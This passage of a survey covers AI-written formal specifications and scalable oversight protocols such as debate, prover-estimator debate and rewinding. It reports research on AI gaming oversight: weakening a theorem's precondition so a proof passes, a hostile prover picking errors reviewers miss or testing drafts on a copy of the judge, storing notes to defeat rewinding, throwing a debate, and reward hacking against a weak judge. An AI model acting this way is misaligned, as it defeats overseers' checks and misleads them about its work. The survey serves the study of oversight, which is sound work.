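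Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 tasks of this kind, most of them much harder, from the programming contest site Codeforces. The agents wrote specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Contestants on the site try to break each other's programs with unusual inputs, and these inputs made good tests of whether a specification accepts what it should and rejects the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

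These models are several generations old, and each had only 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. More surprisingly, they could often write the program but not the specification. Of the tasks where GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a wrong specification, the researchers could compare 187 with its ordinary programming, and it had solved 153 of those in Python.

### Statements that compile

When a model translates a mathematical statement into Lean, Lean can check that the result is well formed, but this is a weak test, since "0 = 0" also passes. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but two language models acting as judges considered only 57.7% faithful. People then reviewed all 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and a majority of reviewers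 confirmed 54 as real errors.

One of the 54 is about a nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. According to the textbook, such a set contains the identity matrix. The Lean version is false, even though it looks like a word-for-word translation. Readers of the textbook understand that the matrices have inverses, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so that the operation always returns something. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity.

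The researchers also tested the agent with access to Lean's error messages. Without any tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, but the number that compiled and were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. The judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that the agent finished in one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Hard statements take more steps, which explains some of the difference, but an agent can also get rid of an error message by changing the theorem.

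More recent models have closed most of this gap. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. Two strong models reviewed the 54 rejected translations, found only 4 real errors, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. GPT-5.2 also graded two translations differently in nine cases where Lean proved them equivalent.

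This evidence is limited because Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, for undergraduate mathematics the judge now seems weaker than the translator, which makes its verdicts hard to use. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct.

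### How a false step gets a valid proof

Some people want to use Lean to check a language model's reasoning one step at a time. The translator that puts each step into Lean has to translate wrong steps as faithfully as right ones. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) found that many translators don't do this.

In one of their examples, a step of reasoning goes from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 45. This is correct, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The researchers changed 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Its translation was:

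For every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5, so the assumption never holds and the theorem is vacuous, with a valid proof. The same assumption would also prove that 3^(x+2) is 52. For the correct step, Kimina had made x a real number (about 1.46), so that theorem is not vacuous.

To measure how common this is, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a language model make each one false with a small change. Eight systems translated both versions. A separate AI prover then tried to prove each translation, and also its negation. If the prover succeeds on the translation of a false step, the translator has silently corrected the mistake. The method needs no human translations for comparison, and the corrections it detects are nearly always real, since the researchers estimate that about 98% of the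 altered steps were false.

All four systems trained specifically for translation silently corrected many false steps. Goedel, which translated correct steps best, was also the most likely to correct false ones on the harder problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected false steps much less often. But a good score on this test doesn't establish faithfulness, because a translator that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

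### Models of real systems

An AI system can also get the model M wrong. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can describe eleven real pieces of software in TLA+, a language for specifying how programs that run at the same time interact. One is the part of the database Etcd that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of the data in agreement. That part has 2,159 lines of code, and an AI-written description of it has 385.

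Tolmach and Klaus report that when the benchmark's developers asked Claude for such a description, it gave them more or less the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Another case involved ZooKeeper, a system whose servers vote for a leader. The real code overwrites a server's old vote when a new one arrives, but the AI-written description kept both. With three servers, one that changed its vote could then give each of two candidates a majority. Across leading AI models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and around 46% for agreement with the code.

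Planning software shows the same pattern. A language model translates a user's description of a goal into a formal planning language, and a planner finds the actions that achieve it. If the user wants the red box on the shelf but the translation specifies the blue one, the planner will produce a correct plan for moving the blue box. *Planetarium* (2024) therefore compares the meaning of each translation with the intended meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that more than 96% of translations were syntactically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

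Those figures are old. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) found in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* that six newer models got more than 92% of goals right. But those goals came from video game testers, and translating them is a narrower task, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better models.

### When one system writes everything

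Lean's procedure for untrusted proofs depends on a trusted person writing the theorem's statement. That safeguard disappears if one AI system writes the model, the statement and the proof.

Suppose a bank wants a program that pays out money, along with a proof that it never pays more than the account holds. An AI system writes a program that forgets to check the balance, so the proof fails. The system could repair the program, or it could make the proof trivial by adding a line to the precondition requiring that the requested amount be at most the balance. The line doesn't look suspicious, because many real functions leave such checks to the code that calls them. But if no other program makes the check, customers can overdraw their accounts even though the theorem is still valid.

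Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of looking for the bug, even if it has no intention to deceive. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a likely side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean proofs, since a mistaken statement has a proof only if the translator repairs it. General-purpose models make silent corrections less often, which fits this explanation, although they are also far larger.

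The error rates in these studies come from systems that were trying to do the task. A low rate of honest mistakes is weak evidence about a hostile system, which would pick the mistake reviewers are least likely to notice. If it had a copy of the judge, it could also test its drafts in private. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex, judging its own specifications, approved 49 of 191 wrong ones, or about 26%. If each wrong draft had an independent 26% chance of approval, a system would need about four drafts on average to get one past that judge.

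The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the prover write the statement, and to settle it before anyone starts on the proof. A second AI system could write it, provided that system gains nothing from an easy proof. The statement can still be wrong by accident, so it needs checking whoever writes it.

### Checking the specification

The check that takes the least work is for vacuity. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, use the verifier to try to prove that no input meets the precondition, or that every output meets the postcondition. If either proof succeeds, the specification is worthless. The first test would expose the impossible assumption in the theorem about 3^x = 5. But it detects only complete vacuity, so a precondition that admits only the empty list would pass.

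It also misses conditions that somebody left out. In an example from *VerusEval*, a program should return the shortest list in a collection. The specification requires the result to be as short as the shortest list, but doesn't require it to be in the collection. If the collection contains the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program that returns [9] therefore meets the specification.

Testers can catch many such omissions with deliberately broken programs. They take a correct program, introduce a fault, and check that the specification now rejects it. For example, the program that returns an empty list for every input shows that "the output is in order" is an incomplete specification of sorting, because an empty list satisfies it. When Agarwal and colleagues tested only whether specifications accepted correct inputs and outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex passed on 77% of tasks. When they also tested whether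 the specifications rejected incorrect ones, it passed on 58%.

Testing a specification relies on somebody thinking of the possible faults. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that running more tests can't establish that a program is correct, and the same applies to a specification. In *VerusEval*, tests rejected 23.6% of the specifications whose proofs the verifier had accepted. Of those that passed the tests, the researchers could prove only 63.2% equivalent to a reference specification. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, since a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two specifications differ.

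A fuzzer can search for conflicts between a rule and the code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a tool in which an AI system infers rules and writes them into the program as assertions, which are conditions the program checks as it runs. The fuzzer then tries to violate them. On two benchmarks, this found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents did. When an assertion fails, someone has to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong. A rule that is too weak never fails, so the fuzzer can't expose it.

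People who don't read Lean can have a second model translate the formal statement back into words, and compare the result with what they meant. This works well for missing conditions that a careful translator would notice, but badly for hidden conventions. The faulty statement about matrices would probably come back as "closed under products and inverses", as in the textbook, because the trouble is in how Mathlib defines an inverse. The second model may also describe the author's likely intent instead of the formal statement.

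Another option is to have several systems formalise the same sentence independently and compare the results by proof. Zhang and colleagues did this with 183 pairs of accepted translations. A tool proved 113 pairs equivalent and couldn't settle the other 70 within the time allowed. Two equivalent translations can both be wrong, and systems trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If all of them overlook the convention about inverses, the proof of equivalence will succeed even though the translations are wrong.

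Comparison with a trusted reference avoids this problem, but Dantas and colleagues call the task circular, because checking a formal specification this way requires a correct formalisation to begin with. Human-written references can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues screened 762 reference specifications, flagged 61 as doubtful and judged 36 of those probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written files that had failed against the original turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

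Someone ultimately has to read the specification, and people disagree about whether one is right. In *Beyond Compilation*, any two human reviewers agreed on about 70% to 75% of the 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. In two cases, a majority of reviewers accepted a translation in which Lean later confirmed an error. One of these translations left out a condition, which made the statement false. Because reviewers can disagree, *KaPilot* (2026), a study of AI-written specifications for Rust code, had two of its authors separately label each specification as good or bad. They counted a specification as bad if the program passed verification but the specification was vacuous or incomplete.

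Reviewers need to see a theorem's definitions and context as well as its statement. According to *MathAtlas* (2026), earlier work on faithfulness did not consider whether definitions match, yet a theorem can be faithful word for word and still rest on a wrong definition. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives reviewers the surrounding definitions from the textbook. Four experts spent about eight person-months preparing its test cases. Some of these cannot be judged without further context, because the sentence has two readings and the translation is faithful to only one.

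### Short statements and long proofs

The optimists' best argument is that people need to read only the specifications, which are much shorter than the proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines and its statement has one. The proofs for the 123 libraries are about ten times as long as that proof and cover 239 entry points. In *KaPilot*, the longest AI-written specifications averaged between 18 and 26 lines per function. At 26 lines each, specifications for 239 functions would come to about 6,200 lines, which a few engineers could read in a week or two.

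This is a real advantage, and it should grow as proofs become easier to produce. But the 6,200 lines would not include the definitions they use, which can nearly double the length, as in the classification of finite simple groups. For the libraries, those definitions would include models of the processor and of Linux. The length of a specification is also a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The bank's bad precondition is one line long, but a reviewer can spot it only if she knows what the other programs do.

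A second argument is that writing a formal statement is useful even if nobody finishes the proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's own software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They attribute such results to formalisation forcing people and models to be explicit about behaviour and assumptions. Anybody can confirm a bug found this way in the real program, even if the formal model was not faithful to it, but a conclusion that no further bugs exist does depend on the formal model being faithful.

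Formalising also shows where a sentence has more than one meaning. Dantas and colleagues report on a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, the kind of formula Seshia used for the braking system. Its translations were correct 44.4% of the time without help and 86.1% of the time when it could ask the user which meaning they intended. To ask such a question, a program can search for a situation that satisfies one candidate formula but not the other. The user then only has to say whether that situation is acceptable.

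For the limit on blackouts, an AI system could write out all three readings of "relative to doing nothing" and describe a storm in which they give different results. This is probably the most useful thing it can do with a vague safety claim, and it needs no new technology, but it works only if the user knows which result they want. Textbook theorems and contest problems suit these benchmarks because the people who wrote them had a definite meaning in mind and tried to state it exactly. People who ask for a "safe" power grid may not have decided what they want in that storm, or may disagree about it, in which case the AI system has no intended meaning to recover.

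## Can a weaker verifier check a claim that has no formal statement?

Suppose an AI system drafts a 300-page contract and claims that every clause is fair to both parties. This claim can have a definite meaning even if nobody defines "fair". We can call it true if experienced lawyers would accept every clause, given as much time as they needed to read carefully. That reading might take months, so the aim is to ask the lawyers only a few questions and still find out what they would conclude.

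*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as what computer scientists call an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can consult but nobody can look inside. If the oracle is O, then O(u) is a person's answer to question u. A written plan M, such as "ask about each clause and answer yes if all are fair", may consult O any number of times. The claim then becomes "M, with access to O, outputs yes", where O supplies the judgements that people can't put into a formula.

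### Telling two graphs apart

In an interactive proof, the verifier checks a claim by asking the prover questions that the prover can't predict. A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The prover claims that two graphs are really different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A hexagon and a pair of triangles, for example, both have six points with two lines at each, but they are different graphs. With thousands of points, a weak verifier may be unable to see this, but it can still test the prover:

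1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph's points and shows the result to the prover.
3. It asks which graph the shuffled copy came from.

If the graphs are different, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin, and the prover is right only half the time. Its chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row is then about one in a million.

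*Neural Interactive Proofs* gives two general requirements. An honest prover must very probably convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover may convince it of a false one except with small probability (soundness). The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. PAC verification, which checks claims about generalization, is another kind of interactive proof.

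### Why a person can't replace a formula

The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions also have values for other numbers. For example, at x = 3 and y = 5, "x or y" equals −7. Such values have no logical meaning, but they help the verifier catch a lying prover. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. So a prover who lies about a polynomial will almost certainly be wrong at a point the verifier picks at random.

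The proof of IP = PSPACE rewrites a computation as a polynomial, and this method fails when the computation includes questions to a person. A lawyer can say whether clause 14 is fair, but her judgement does not come as a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at x = 3. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it does not hold for every oracle that all parties could consult.

A cleverer proof wouldn't help, because some computations with an oracle have no efficient interactive proof (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). Take the claim "An odd number of this contract's 10,000 sentences are ambiguous". Changing the answer for one sentence reverses the result, so a verifier who skips any sentence can miss a false claim. The paper quotes the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize, meaning it must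 hold with any oracle, to be relevant to AI safety.

### Two competing provers

A second prover solves the problem of the ambiguous sentences. Debater A gives an answer for every sentence, debater B names one that is wrong, and the lawyer reads only that sentence. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of contest, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides who wins.

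"AI Safety via Debate" proves that a fast judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Such a question can be written as a game in which we want to know whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on, until the final position passes a simple test. The debaters choose the moves and the judge applies the test. The result relativizes, which means it still holds when the test includes a question to a person, and the proof doesn't require her judgment to be expressed as a polynomial. The paper presents these results only as analogies, since no practical learning algorithm is likely to play perfectly on all such questions.

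The judge has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple logical steps. Debater A writes down the result of every step, and debater B points to one that is wrong. The judge reads B's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the pointer takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits.

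Perfect play in a debate may require unlimited computing power. In doubly efficient debate, the honest debater needs only a little more computing time than the task itself, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that with this method, the number of questions put to people need not grow with the length of the task.

In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. A follows a written plan for reviewing the literature, which includes leaving out flawed studies. For each study, A states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75%. If B objects to one of these figures, the judge asks human raters about that study only. A wins if the share of raters who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

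A fixed number of questions can still be large. It depends on K, which limits how much the final result can shift when the probabilities of the human answers shift slightly. Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, but reducing them would not remove the dependence on K. K can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

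The researchers also proved a version of their main theorem in Lean, so a proof checker can confirm that the protocol works for every oracle of the right kind, even though it can't evaluate a caffeine study.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Doubly efficient debate requires A to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. Letting A give an outline and expand only the part that B challenges would take less work, but it allows A to win with a false claim.

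Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime. B runs a quick test which shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A divides the possible values of the smallest factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor is not in it. One of these ten claims must be false. To find out which, B would have to factor the number, and much of today's encryption relies on that being infeasible. B can only guess, with a one in ten chance of being right. If A then divides the chosen range into ten again, B's chance of guessing correctly both times is one in 100. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, meaning one that both debaters know is flawed although neither can find the flaw.

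In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), B estimates how likely each part of A's argument is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. A then picks a part and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and a person answers the question in the last round. A gains only by correctly predicting the direction of B's error. For the 600-digit number, B can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't systematically pick ranges where 90% is too high or too low.

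By the theorem, B can always find good enough estimates with computing power not too far above A's. The extra work grows very fast with the number of parts per round, from a factor of about 1,500 for three parts to about 11 billion for ten, so each round has to divide the claim into only a few parts.

An honest A also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. "Most studies find that the drug works" is stable if two-thirds of them do, because a few flawed studies wouldn't change the majority. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is unstable because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. The honest debater's guaranteed reward can also be tiny. With ten levels of debate and the drug example's degree of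 stability, it is about one four-millionth of the largest possible reward in the last round, which would be hard to detect in training.

An early version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the separate probability of each part. Three of the present authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

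### One prover and spot checks

Debate assumes that at least one debater argues for the truth and is as capable as its opponent. Chen and colleagues remove the second debater, so they need neither assumption. They instead assume that the computation is robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers can't change the result.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100,000 human judgements, and ε is 1%. The prover supplies all 100,000 answers and gives an ordinary interactive proof that the conclusion follows from them. This proof contains no oracle, so the arithmetic method works. If the conclusion is false, more than 1,000 answers must be wrong. The verifier asks people 300 randomly chosen questions and has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer.

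The claim about the contract is not robust, because a single unfair clause makes it false. Spot checks could support "at least 99% of the clauses are fair", but many safety claims are about things that must never happen. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This corrects occasional errors but doesn't help when one clause out of thousands decides the result.

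They also give a protocol that needs only one query when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. This suits a database better than a person, because software can encode a database as such a polynomial.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check robust computations with less work when the verifier controls the computer the prover runs on. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. The protocol needs no cryptography, but it fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

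In a test, Guan and colleagues checked computations of up to 67 million calls to a classifier of handwritten digits. The verifier typically made about 76 calls and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. So few calls are enough only if the result stays the same when roughly 30% of the classifier's answers in the full computation are wrong, and most human plans are far less robust than that. For computations of fewer than about seven million calls, running the whole computation was faster than checking it.

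| Protocol | Questions to people | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | One test at the end | Both debaters play perfectly |
| Doubly efficient debate | A fixed number, which grows with K² | An honest debater can predict human answers; people could check every step of the argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | One at the end | The honest prover has a stable argument and knows the answer to each part |
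| Single prover, robust computation | About 1/ε, or more in some versions | No share of wrong answers up to ε changes the result |
| Single prover with rewinding | About 1/ε | The same, and the verifier controls all of the prover's memory |

### When the oracle is wrong

All these theorems assume the oracle's answers are correct. If the claim is about what lawyers would conclude after months of reading, a tired lawyer's quick answer is only an estimate of O(u). Asking more people reduces random error and helps with some of the disagreement among raters, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most people make.

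Debaters can also steer the debate towards such mistakes. If people wrongly reject one sound step in 100, an argument with 1,000 sound steps contains about ten that they would reject, and B only has to name one of them to win. Training then rewards A for saying what people will accept, whether or not it is true.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how easily style can sway a judge. They had AI systems debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side tried to manipulate the judge with fallacies, jargon, extra length or repeated appeals to an early impression. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect might be smaller for an average attempt, because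 the researchers had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, and larger for a debater that had trained for millions of rounds.

Debate can still help people judge a claim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, the share went from 51% to 49%.

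Guessing would give 50%, and the debate group had only about 90 people, so their final score is within the margin of error of guessing. The result is better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that it reliably leads people to the truth. The researchers also combined people's votes into group decisions, weighted by confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

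AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. One-sided advice can mislead AI judges even when nobody intends it to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Asking the explainer to be persuasive made no further difference on average.

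Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports this, but a debater arguing for what it believes may still be wrong. Carro and colleagues also found contrary evidence in one case. When three copies of the same AI judge discussed a debate, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. When the panel used different models, the lone judge was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

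### Training provers and verifiers

The theorems describe ideal players, so researchers have trained real models to play. *Neural Interactive Proofs* describes an experiment in which a small network had to tell whether two graphs of about ten points were the same. The network learned to do this almost perfectly when it could question a stronger network, but did no better than before when it could only receive a message. This fits the theory, because the test with the shuffled graphs also depends on the verifier's questions.

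A second experiment used programs, some with a small bug, written for tasks described in ordinary language. GPT-4o argued about whether a program met its description, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini decided. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Both models are now old. The paper also warns that the theoretical guarantees do not carry over to trained networks.

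Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to reduce this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form the verifier can check.

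The most relevant training experiment is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A Gemini model learned to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model's judgments of its answers as its only reward. Without debate, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

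This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers could detect this problem in mathematics because they could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. Nobody has a list of correct answers for claims like "this contract is fair".

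In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a judge, using five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no further improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

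### Claims without checkable parts

An AI system trained on millions of medical records might correctly predict that a patient will get worse, without any argument a doctor could follow step by step. Doubly efficient debate doesn't cover such claims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list covering them as an open problem.

One reply is that the system needs only one good argument for its conclusion, even if it reached that conclusion another way. To argue that a patient needs help now, it could point to three test results that doctors already consider warning signs. If no such argument exists, prover-estimator debate rejects the claim even if it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one when the claim is that a new drug is harmless, but not when it is that a patient needs help now.

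### What changes compared with a formal proof

When people judge a claim, no one has to settle the meaning of its words in advance. If a new kind of vehicle appears, a formal predicate for "vehicle" gives whatever answer its old definition implies, while a person can consider the new case. People can also take context into account without listing everything that might matter.

This does not settle disputes about values. A panel that cares most about equal error rates and one that cares most about equally reliable ratings are two different oracles, so a protocol can reach opposite verdicts on COMPAS depending on which panel it uses. Careful thought also cannot supply missing facts. If nobody knows about the bug in somebody else's server, lawyers and engineers may all agree that a message is safe and be wrong.

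The evidence is also harder to pass on. Anyone can rerun a proof checker on the Riemann proof in ten years. A recording of the test with the two graphs proves nothing to a third person, because the verifier could have told the prover how the coin landed. With debate, an outsider also has to believe that both debaters did their best, and an AI system might lose on purpose to let a false claim pass.

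The two methods can be combined, as they are in the protocols with a single prover. A proof can show that the conclusion follows from the human answers, so people only have to check those answers. For the contract, software could prove that the payment schedule adds up and that no two deadlines conflict. The lawyers would then only have to review the clauses where "fair" is in doubt.
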